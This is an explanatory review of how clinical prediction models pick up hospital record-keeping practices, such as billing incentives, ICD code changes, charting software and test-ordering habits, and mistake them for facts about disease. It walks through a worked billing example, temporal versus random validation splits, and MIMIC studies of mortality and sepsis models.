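# When models learn institutional practice instead of the thing it records

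## How a change in record-keeping can pass for a fact about people

Machine-learning models that estimate illness, credit risk or fitness for a job learn from records that hospitals, lenders and employers keep for their own purposes. An organisation's institutional practice is its way of recording, coding, billing, measuring, treating or selecting people. A practice change is a dated change in that practice, such as a new scanner, a new set of diagnosis codes or a new rule about what a lender must report. It alters the data, and a model trained on records from before and after the change can learn the alteration and appear to have learned something about the people. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a model's inputs may encode institutional practice, referral pathways or treatment decisions when its users think they encode disease.

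### A billing rule that doubles a risk

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients in the year before a new billing rule and 1,000 in the year after, and 100 patients in each year have a certain illness. Before the rule, doctors record the diagnosis for 60 patients. The rule pays more for patients with the diagnosis, and afterwards doctors record it for 120. So doctors failed to record the illness in at least 40 patients who had it in the first year, and recorded it for at least 20 who didn't have it in the second.

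Now a developer trains a model on all 2,000 records to predict the diagnosis. The developer leaves out the dates, but the hospital introduced a new admission form along with the rule, and that form has a field the old one lacked. The field's presence shows only which period a record comes from. The diagnosis appears in 6% of records without the field and 12% of records with it, so the model doubles its estimate of risk when the field is present, even though the true risk is 10% in both years.

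Training rewards this. Suppose it minimises the average squared gap between the model's probability and the record, which counts 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for none. A model that gave every patient the true risk of 10% would average 0.0820, while one that gives 6% or 12% according to the field would average 0.0810. The difference is tiny, but it favours the wrong model, and a bigger sample from the same two years would not remove it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that more data from the same sources does not correct a systematic bias.

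A common score for such models is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (a tie counts as half). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The form field alone scores 0.59 against the recorded diagnosis and exactly 0.5 against true illness. In a real hospital, the developer could compute only the first of these scores.

Something close to this has happened with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, gives payment rules for sepsis as an example of an incentive that changes the data. Its supplement cites work by Gohil and colleagues on new US sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while the reported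 mortality of sepsis patients fell. Mortality would be expected to fall if milder cases had begun to receive the label, though better care would lower it too.

### Why the usual test misses it

Before anyone relies on the model, the developer tests it on records held back from training. In a random split, the test records come from the same years as the training records. If the developer holds back a fifth of the 2,000 records at random, the test set has about 200 patients from each year, with about 12 diagnoses in the first year and 24 in the second. The model predicts rates of 6% and 12%, which match the test records. Training and test cases drawn from one sample follow the same distribution, as Dockès and colleagues explain, so there is no difference between them for the test to detect.

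A temporal split trains on earlier years and tests only on later ones. A model trained only on the first year has no data on the new field, and it predicts 6% for a typical patient when the actual rate is 12%. The field also no longer helps rank patients, since every test patient has it.

That works only if the cut falls in the right place. If it falls in the middle of the second year, the training data already include patients under the new rule. The model learns to predict 12% when the field is present, and since all the later patients have the field, the forecast matches their records. The choice of date can also matter outside medicine. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random splits with splits by date for three models that predict clicks. At one cut-off date, the random split gave an AUROC about 0.014 higher. At another, the difference was below 0.001,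 and for two of the three models the random split gave the lower score.

In medicine the gap can be larger. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) tested six kinds of model on a task about switching children from intravenous to oral antibiotics, holding back the most recent fifth of patients for the temporal test. Logistic regression, the simplest of the six, scored 0.847 on the random split and 0.780 on the temporal one. Four others lost between 0.04 and 0.10. The sixth improved slightly, but its score on the random split was barely above chance. We can't tell from these scores whether a change in practice caused the declines, because the later children may have been different.

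The main weakness of temporal splits is that they can show that something changed but not what changed. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study that forecasts clinical assessments, reports that the share of recorded gastrointestinal dysfunction doubled, as in the billing example, from 26.5% in the training period to 53.8% in the test period. The study attributes the rise to a change in the patient population, because the training period ended before the COVID-19 pandemic and the test period fell during it. That explanation is sensible, but nobody could distinguish it from a new billing rule using the two percentages alone.

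A temporal split can also introduce distortion. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) first sorted trials by start date. Its data covered only trials that had ended, so the late starters in the test set were all short. Sorting by completion date reduced the problem. The order of events can also be hard to recover. MIMIC, a public research database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, protects privacy by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount. This preserves each patient's own timeline but scrambles the order between patients. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) had to rebuild an approximate order from the admission year before it could split by time. *bioLeak* (2026) states the general rule that a split has to match the task the model will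 perform. A model that will be used on next year's patients should therefore be tested on later years than those it was trained on.

### Two roads from the inputs to the label

To attribute a change in the data to the billing rule, one needs an account of how the data came about. A causal graph provides this account in a drawing where an arrow means that one thing influences another. The graph for the billing example has four items: disease, practice, the model's inputs and the recorded label (the answer the model learns to predict). Disease has an arrow to the inputs because it causes fever or a shadow on a scan, and one to the label because ill people tend to get diagnoses. Practice affects the inputs through the new form and the label through the payment, so it has arrows to both as well. Disease and practice do not influence each other.

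An input can therefore predict the label by two paths, one through disease and the other through practice. Subbaswamy and Saria, in *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), call a path stable if it holds from one setting to the next and unstable if it does not. A model fitted to both paths cannot separate them on its own.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, turn this into a condition that a dataset either meets or fails. They split a medical image into the features that the disease causes, X_Z, and the features that reveal which group the patient belongs to, X_A. The group may be a sex or an age band, or the set of patients who went through a particular scanner. With Y for the label, a dataset is free of bias if

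P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

The condition is that the group features add no information about the label once the disease features are known. The billing data don't meet this condition, because if two patients have identical symptoms, the one whose record has the new field is more likely to have the diagnosis. When the condition fails, a model trained only to predict the label often becomes able to predict the group too.

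The condition can fail if group membership affects how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people label it. The billing rule is an example of the third. Jones and colleagues stress that different causal stories can fit the same data equally well and still call for different remedies. Choosing between them therefore requires knowledge of how the hospital works, which has to come from outside the dataset.

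### Confounders, shortcuts and shifts

The recorded diagnosis in the example is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome of interest. Nearly all medical labels are proxies, and their quality varies. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat a biopsy result as a gold-standard proxy for skin cancer. They contrast it with tumour outlines that radiologists draw by hand. A model trained on those outlines will reproduce the way those radiologists draw, regardless of the true anatomy.

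Machine-learning researchers often use "confounder" for any factor that influences both a model's inputs and its labels and so creates an association between them that the target does not explain. The billing rule is a confounder in this sense. The term is narrower in epidemiology, where Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses "confounding" only for the bias that arises when a treatment and an outcome share a common cause.

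Dockès and colleagues object to applying the usual remedies for confounding to prediction. They predicted who smokes among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using training and test groups of different ages. Subtracting the effect of age from the inputs, a standard remedy, made the predictions worse in every configuration because age also carried information about smoking. They argue that for pure prediction, an association is useful whether or not it is causal. The argument is sound when the label is what one wants to predict. It has much less force for the billing rule, where the developer wants to know about illness but has only recorded diagnoses.

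A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the phenomenon the model is meant to detect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, dislike the word because it suggests cheating. They point out that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why, so a model that infers such things from the data is doing what experts do. As a rough test for shortcuts, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model at work in a setting without the bias and asking whether the link would still be there. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, while a link between a form field and illness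 would disappear.

Before making a prediction, a model turns each case into a set of internal numbers called a representation. These numbers can contain information about both institutional practice and disease, whether or not the prediction depends on that information. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses "disentanglement" for the convenient case in which separate numbers control separate sources of variation.

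Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in how common each label is (prior shift) and in the chance of a label given the inputs (concept shift). A model trained before the billing rule and used after it is subject to all three at once. Confounding can also remain when there is no shift. A model trained on both years and used in a third, still under the new rule, will keep predicting 12%, which will match the records but still overstate illness.

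### Four ways for practice to enter the data

Sometimes the code for a fact changes while the fact stays the same. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals using the same standard vocabulary can file equivalent blood tests under different codes, and that one hospital can do so in successive years. A model trained on the old code then loses an input, because that column is empty. No confounding is involved, and a translation table fixes the problem if the old and new codes correspond one to one. Often they do not. When US hospitals changed diagnosis codes in October 2015, one in six diagnostic categories shifted in frequency by more than 20%, according to an analysis of insurance claims by Ellis and colleagues, cited by Finlayson and colleagues.

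A label can also change its meaning while keeping its name, as under the billing rule. Strictly, this is measurement error. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes measurement bias as resulting from a difference between the measured and true values, and calls the error differential when it depends on something besides the true value. Here the error depends on the period. The rule does not affect whether anyone is ill, so it does not confound anything with true illness. It is a common cause of the form field and the *recorded* diagnosis, so the broad use of "confounder" fits. Castro and colleagues see no clear fix for such a change without assumptions about its mechanism, and suggest that people may have to relabel the cases.

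A change in treatment differs from a change in record-keeping because it alters what happens to patients, and the record may be accurate. Pate and colleagues, cited by Finlayson and colleagues, found that a model of cardiovascular risk in England drifted away from the true rates over time, most likely because of the spread of statins, which lower cholesterol. If a new protocol adds an order to the chart and also saves lives, it is a common cause of a model input and the real outcome, which is confounding in the strict sense. But when the input is the reason for the treatment, the treatment is a causal step between the input and the outcome. In one well-known dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often than those without it because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The association was real, but it would have been dangerous to conclude from it that such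 patients could safely go home.

Finally, the rule for who gets recorded can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose a hospital admits people who have either a fever or a positive test. Among those admitted, everyone without a fever must have a positive test, even if the two are unrelated in the surrounding town. This is selection bias, which *Causal Inference* traces to conditioning on a common effect, here admission. Not every selection rule has this effect. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, a model estimates the size of a tumour from a scan. Discarding poor-quality scans left the relation between scan and tumour size intact, but leaving out patients who had received little contrast agent, the substance that makes tissue show up, distorted it.

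### A new scanner makes a new hospital

Researchers first encountered these problems as differences between places. In 1961 Homer Warner built what Lasko and colleagues describe as the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Twenty years later Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic engine at one site that worked at others. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in time *and* space, so the same hospital counts as a new site a few years later. If the hospital has replaced its scanner, the model receives different images of the same diseases, just as it would from a hospital across the country. One model of retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5% on familiar scans and 46% on scans from another type of machine.

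Developers can check how a model handles differences between hospitals by training it on several and testing it on one left out. They cannot do the same for next year's practice, because no records of it exist yet.

By 2021 hospital managers shared this concern. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had switched off a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic Systems, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and therefore the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made this decision, wrote their letter as a checklist for clinicians and similar committees. It sorts the causes of dataset shift into three groups.

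| Group | Changes on the checklist | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Measuring devices; terminologies for storing data; software | A more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, changes what a detectable level means |
| Population and setting | Patient groups; type of clinic; treatments; disease incidence; season; unexpected events | A city hospital acquires rural practices |
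| Behaviour | Payment incentives; patients' habits; clinical practice; names and definitions of diseases; users' reactions to the AI system | After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms seek tests |

The grouping sorts changes by source, which suits a committee that has to know whom to ask. It is less useful for working out what a model has learned. For example, a new code set falls under technology and a new payment incentive under behaviour, but both can alter what a recorded diagnosis means, and a model trained on data from before and after either change can pick it up in the same way.

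## Intensive care records: new software in 2008, new diagnosis codes in 2015

In 2008, the intensive care units at the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC database replaced their recording software. In October 2015 the hospital, along with the rest of the US, moved from version 9 to version 10 of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses and billing. Models trained on records from before one of these changes have often done worse, sometimes much worse, on records from after it.

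That can happen in two ways. A model may have learned the hospital's old habits along with the illnesses, so that its predictions go wrong when the habits change. Or it may have learned about illness well enough and then lost inputs it relied on, which is the only case where a translation table can help.

### Heart rate moves to another column

Every kind of measurement in MIMIC has an item number. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue, the Philips system that the hospital used until 2008, and became item 220045 in its successor, MetaVision. The numbers for the other vital signs and laboratory results changed too. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how this affected prediction in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*.

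The public database hides the year of care, so the researchers obtained the real years under a special agreement. They used each patient's first stay in intensive care, excluding children and stays shorter than 36 hours, which left 21,877 stays. A model used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) or, in a separate task, whether the stay would last more than three days (47% did).

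The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 measurement items, averaged by the hour. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing, because staff don't run every test on every patient every hour. The researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last known value forward. For each item, they also gave the model a flag for whether staff had measured it in that hour and the time since they last did.

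They tried four formats for the measurements. The raw format kept all 181 items as separate columns. Principal component analysis reduced the data to 68 columns by combining columns that vary together. Another automatic method matched the words in item names to concepts in a large medical vocabulary and pooled items that shared a concept. For the fourth format, experts sorted the 181 items by hand into 68 clinical concepts. Items 211 and 220045 both became heart rate, and three separate MetaVision items for glucose became one.

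Three training schedules kept the years in order. The first trained a model once, on data from 2001 and 2002. The second retrained it each year on the previous year's data alone, and the third retrained it each year on data from all previous years. For comparison, a random split ignored the dates, as most published work on MIMIC had done. The table gives AUROCs for predicting death, using the third schedule for every column except the random split. "Largest fall" is the drop from 2003, the first test year, to the worst later year.

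| Model | Raw items, random split | Raw items, average by year | Raw items, largest fall | Expert groups, average by year | Expert groups, largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network for data with gaps) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

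The random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, had its score fall by 0.29 on the raw items. This drop was not visible in its random-split score of 0.82. For long stays, its largest drop was 0.10 on the raw items and 0.03 on the expert groups.

The raw format failed because the new software stored the same measurements in different columns. For a 2009 patient with a heart rate of 130, a model trained on CareVue records reads heart rate from column 211, which is now empty. The 130 is in column 220045, which was empty for every patient in training, so the model could not have learned to use it. The extra flags make the problem worse. In the old columns, they indicate that staff measured nothing, which would have been extremely unusual for an intensive care patient in 2005.

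So most of the fall seems to come from lost inputs. The best evidence is that much of it went away once experts put the old and new items in the same column. The outcome being predicted was also death, and new software doesn't change what counts as a death. Finally, a model trained only on CareVue records could not have learned the difference between the two systems.

Nestor and colleagues point out that anyone can tell from the data which system produced a record, even with the dates hidden. If death rates differed between the two periods, a model trained on both could have used this clue, as the model in the billing example used the form field. None of the reported scores isolates that effect.

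Performance still declined after the grouping, especially for the LSTM, which fell by 0.13. Part of this decline may come from changes that a shared column cannot correct. In 2004, for instance, staff suddenly began to record one blood pressure item far more often. The item kept its number, but its flags no longer meant quite the same thing.

The automatic formats did much worse than the experts' format. Principal component analysis scored below even the raw items, because it looks for columns that vary together and the old and new columns were never in use at the same time. Matching items by name helped the GRU-D and the logistic regression somewhat, but not the other two models. Even with yearly retraining on raw items, most models recovered slowly after 2008, and the GRU-D needed about two years of new records before it began to improve. The experts' format depended on people who knew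 that items 211 and 220045 were the same thing, and their list of matches is of no use to a hospital with different software.

### Sepsis models meet the new codes

The health news outlet STAT later investigated whether commercial sepsis algorithms become less accurate over time in a similar way, and Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) ran the experiments, reported in *AI Gone Astray*. The algorithms were not public, so the researchers built their own models from feature lists that two companies, Dascena and Epic, had published. Dascena's list consists of age and six vital signs. Epic's has more than 40 entries, including laboratory results, medication orders, wounds and chronic illnesses. The researchers' version of the Epic model used ICD codes to identify nine of these illnesses.

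The data came from about 50,000 first stays in intensive care at the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each model used up to 24 hours of records to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours after the records ended. For each feature list, Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a simple recurrent network on 2008–2010 and tested them on each period. They also ran a random split over all the years. They then repeated the training and testing with the ICD codes removed from the Epic list. Every AUROC in the table is an average of three runs.

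| Inputs and model | Random split, all years | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dascena list, recurrent network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena list, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic list, recurrent network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic list, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
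| Epic list without ICD codes, recurrent network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic list without ICD codes, logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The recurrent network with the full Epic list has the best random-split score in the table and the worst score in the last period, when it did barely better than chance. Without the diagnosis codes, it scored 0.671 in that period. Yang and colleagues explain that a model trained on 2008–2010 had seen only ICD-9 codes and could not use the ICD-10 ones.

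Lost inputs can't fully explain the drop. In 2008–2010 the codes added only 0.013 to the network's score (0.729 with them, 0.716 without). If the network had only lost the information in those codes in 2015, its score would probably have fallen to roughly the level of the version that never had them. Instead, it ended up 0.146 below that level.

The feature list suggests a reason, because for five of the nine illnesses, including diabetes and hypertension, it contains only ICD-10 codes. Those inputs were therefore zero for every patient in training and began to vary only in October 2015. A logistic regression usually gives no weight to an input that never varies, so the change would not affect its predictions. The recurrent network, however, used batch normalisation, which divides each input by its spread in the training data. When that spread is almost zero, an input of 1 becomes an enormous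 number. Yang and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but it would explain why the new codes badly harmed the network's performance and not the regression's. If so, the collapse is little evidence about learned habits. It came from feeding the network inputs it had not been trained on, and including the old codes for all nine illnesses would probably have prevented much of it.

Only the models in the random-split column, which trained on all the years at once, could have learned the switch itself. The codes added almost nothing to the recurrent network's score there (0.787 against 0.783), and Yang and colleagues conclude that the codes did not improve overall performance. But the logistic regression improved from 0.669 to 0.724, even though the codes had not helped it within 2008–2010. The scores are consistent with two explanations. The five ICD-10-only illnesses may have become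 informative once training included patients who had them on record, or the model may have used the codes to identify which period a patient came from.

A third possibility is that a code from the current stay reflects events later in that stay, because hospitals generally assign billing codes after discharge. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, measured how much this can matter by training a model to predict a stand-in for death. When they backdated the diagnoses in both training and test records, the AUROC was 0.965. The same model scored 0.642 when the test records contained only what was available at the time, while a model trained on properly dated records reached 0.829.

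### Fewer cultures, later sepsis

Removing the codes restored the recurrent network's performance but did not help the logistic regression, whose score fell by 0.080 with the codes and by 0.082 without them. The score of the logistic regression on Dascena's list, which has no diagnosis codes, also fell, by 0.047. So something besides the codes had changed, most likely the label.

The label follows the Sepsis-3 consensus definition. A patient has sepsis if an organ failure score rises by at least two points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after doctors first suspect an infection. Databases don't record suspicion, so researchers infer it when doctors order antibiotics and send a sample to the microbiology laboratory close together in time. The label is therefore a proxy that depends partly on whether doctors decide to take a sample.

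Antibiotic use at the hospital did not change much over the decade, but staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, mainly because they took fewer between 9 am and 5 pm. Over the same years, the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay.

Changes in sampling can make the average onset of sepsis later even when nobody's illness has changed. Suppose the orders first indicate suspicion of infection at hour 3 and the window closes at hour 27. A patient whose organs begin to fail at hour 30 doesn't count as septic. If later sampling moves the suspicion to hour 12, the window closes at hour 36, and the same patient counts as septic with onset at hour 30. Meanwhile, a patient whose organs fail at hour 7 no longer counts as a case if nobody takes a sample. Adding the late case and losing the early one both raise the average onset time.

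Some of the sampling had little to do with suspected infection, since hospitals often screen patients for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, as a routine on arrival. The number of MRSA screens fell by 86% between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019, while blood cultures fell by only 16%. To the extent that the label counts these screens, a change in screening policy can make the recorded onset of sepsis later. Another possible influence is that the hospital had acquired and partnered with others, as clinicians told Yang and colleagues. This could have changed both who came in and how staff sampled them.

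The delay also affected the inputs. Records stopped six hours before onset, so a patient with onset at hour 9 contributed three hours of data and one with onset at hour 12 contributed six. Zeros filled the rest of the 24 hours, and a model can learn from the number of zeros.

Of the results from this hospital, this one comes closest to showing a model that had learned a practice. A model trained on labels from 2008–2010 learned who was ill and also when the staff of those years tended to send samples. The evidence is circumstantial because the study did not relabel the later patients by the earlier sampling habits and score the models again. Results for other outcomes lend some support. In the same study, models of death in intensive care held up from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019, with the recurrent network rising from 0.745 to 0.777 and the logistic regression slipping only from 0.696 to 0.690.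 Models of long stays did worse, with the network falling from 0.661 to 0.564. Unlike death, which means the same thing whatever the hospital's routines are, a stay of more than three days can result from how the hospital discharges people.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, found much the same pattern in the same database with a different type of neural network and a much larger set of inputs. AUROC fell most for sepsis prediction, by 0.090, and prediction of long stays also did badly. Predictions of death and of who would go on a ventilator were steadier. The ventilator result doesn't quite fit the pattern, because putting a patient on a ventilator is also a decision by doctors.

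They also calculated what the sepsis result would mean for 100 patients on a ward, 11 of whom will develop sepsis, if a model raised an alarm whenever the predicted risk exceeded 10%. By 2017–2019 the old model would miss one more of the 11 than it had in 2008–2010 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. Training on all the years up to 2016 removed the extra miss and some of the extra false alarms. Methods designed to find patterns that stay stable across periods did no better than this ordinary retraining.

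### Old codes as training data

Grouping solved the problem for the vital signs but not for the diagnoses. Fernández-Narro and colleagues sorted every ICD-9 and ICD-10 code in MIMIC hospital admissions into a common set of broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They trained a separate model of in-hospital death for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year. The models still did best on years from their own side of the 2015 code change, although the overall death rate had hardly moved.

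A heart rate of 130 is the same fact under either of the item numbers used before and after the 2008 software change, but a diagnosis does not exist in the record independently of its code. When coders switched to ICD-10, they moved some of what they used to file under one chapter to another, and symptoms and imaging took up a larger share of the total. Admission years in this dataset are uncertain by up to a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but repeating the analysis with three-year groups gave the same result.

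Exact translation between ICD-9 and ICD-10 is often impossible too. *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (2025) reports that in one large health system, only half of the ICD-9 procedure codes shared a mapping with an ICD-10 code. For diagnoses, *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) cites an exact-match rate of 24.3%. These gaps might seem like a reason to discard records from before 2015.

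Liu and Nguyen instead trained one model on ICD-9 and ICD-10 records together to assign the right codes to a hospital's clinical notes. Most earlier models treat each code as an arbitrary symbol, so a model built for one version cannot assign the codes of another. Their model has two components that process text, one for the notes and one for the official description of each code. It can therefore apply what it learns about a code in one version to a code with a similar description in the other, without a table linking them. This is again a way of matching items by name, except that the model learns the matches from data.

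The gain was largest for rare codes, those with fewer than ten appearances, which make up about 18,000 of the 26,000 ICD-10 codes in the database. Their F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds, rose from 8.4 to 10.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a 27% improvement, but the score is still very low. For common codes, the average score per code rose from 27.9 to 29.9. The old records thus helped most where new ones were scarce. This fits with Nestor and colleagues' finding that, where data were plentiful, models using expert groups predicted death about as well with one year of training data as with ten.

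The ICD-10 result is fairly safe from leakage, because only one of 19,802 test patients also appeared in the ICD-9 data from the same database. However, all the records come from one Boston hospital, and mixing ICD versions is easier in this task because the model is supposed to reproduce coders' practice. Using a code as evidence of illness is riskier, since payment also affects which codes get written.

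Foundation models for health records, large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, usually treat each diagnosis code as a symbol unrelated to the others. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) makes the codes less arbitrary by giving the models each code's position in the ICD hierarchy. This improved results and could also help when the data shifted. Representing the hierarchy as a graph transferred better to other datasets than adding it to the sequence of codes.

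### How models have held up in use

The two Boston studies are now dated. They used relatively simple models, and the sepsis models were reconstructions that no hospital had retrained or maintained. Epic's first sepsis model also had fixed coefficients, and outside tests of it gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026. Epic replaced the model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, which trains on each hospital's own records and uses the Sepsis-3 definition.

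The updated model did better in another 2026 study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied a great deal between institutions, and many alarms were false. Local training should help with item numbers and codes that differ between hospitals. It may also tie the model more closely to local sampling habits, because Sepsis-3 labels depend on when a hospital's own staff send samples.

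*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence on the question of habits or lost inputs. It tracked four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. The sepsis model's AUROC barely moved in the first six months of use, from 0.80 before deployment to 0.79, but then fell to 0.75. Its calibration worsened sooner. The calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are spread out as widely as the real ones, fell from 0.99 before deployment to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower figure means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

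Kopanitsa then compared possible causes. For the sepsis model, the decline in calibration was strongly associated with missing inputs (standardised coefficient −0.38) and late ones (−0.27), but barely with changes in patient demographics (−0.04). The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed. This suggests that lost inputs caused the decline, as in 2008, though much less dramatically. It is only an association, and things that worsen over the same months tend to correlate, although the pooled analysis did allow for a trend over time.

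A model's performance does not always decline much over time. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 test of a model that predicts death after surgery, found only a modest drop in AUROC in live use. In a registry of intensive care units in Silesia, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) found that the links between individual risk factors and death had shifted between 2010 and 2020, but some of these shifts offset each other. The study's model still ranked patients well, though it predicted too many deaths in the most recent fifth of the data. Re-estimating the baseline risk can correct that.

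A model can rank patients well even when the numbers it predicts are inaccurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 predicted who would need admission over the following six years. Its AUROC was slightly higher in those years than in training (0.875 against 0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the increase between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further gain.

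## Test orders and treatment rules that look like physiology

Institutional practice also enters medical records when no software or code set has changed. A white blood cell count is on file only because somebody ordered it, usually for a reason, and a patient's survival depends partly on what the hospital did for them. A model trained on these records can learn doctors' decisions along with the state of the body, and what it learns can look like a finding about physiology.

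### A normal result at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the ordering of a laboratory test predicts survival, whatever the result. They studied 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 and checked who was still alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of the 272 kinds of test they examined, having the test on record was associated with a different chance of death, usually a higher one, even after adjusting for age, sex and race. The 22 tests associated with better survival included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

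The researchers then compared how well the timing of tests and their results predicted survival. For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one test from the year at random and found the previous one of the same kind. One model received the two results and any flags marking them as high or low. Another received the hour and weekday of the orders and the time between them. They could make this comparison for 210 kinds of test. For 36, neither model predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the other 174, or 68%.

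Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. The hour predicts survival without affecting it, because people who have blood taken at 4 am are mostly in hospital already, and often a doctor is worried about them. Whether the patient was in hospital explained only part of this association. Some blood measurements also have a daily rhythm, so the hour does not purely reflect medical practice.

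These models were deliberately crude and used one kind of test at a time. Timing would probably add less to a model that could also estimate how ill a patient is from hundreds of results and a list of diagnoses. The 68% is therefore a poor guide to how much a full model relies on timing.

The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and been graded on general health by anaesthetists. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Researchers who include only patients with plenty of data will therefore study a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

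### Data that doctors start

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call data "clinician-initiated" if they result from a clinician's decision. This includes prescriptions, referrals, diagnoses and non-routine test orders, but not routine orders or direct measurements of the patient. A single blood test can produce both kinds of data, since the decision to order it at night is clinician-initiated but the laboratory result is not. The distinction is hard to apply because billing records don't mark which orders were routine.

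One study tested how well a model could predict patient outcomes from doctors' actions alone, using billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The bills list what each hospital did, such as an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests and an aspirin, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers gave a recurrent network the charges from the first calendar day, plus demographic and admission details. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published benchmark that used full records. The corresponding scores were 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission.

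The comparison is loose because the benchmark came from different patients at two hospitals, and the billing model had only half an hour of data for someone who arrived at 11:30 pm. The 0.89 also reflects more than doctors' suspicions, since the model had the patient's age and type of admission, which are informative by themselves. But the figure is still a useful baseline to beat. If a model that uses laboratory values and vital signs also scores 0.89, its developer has little evidence that it provides information doctors haven't already acted on.

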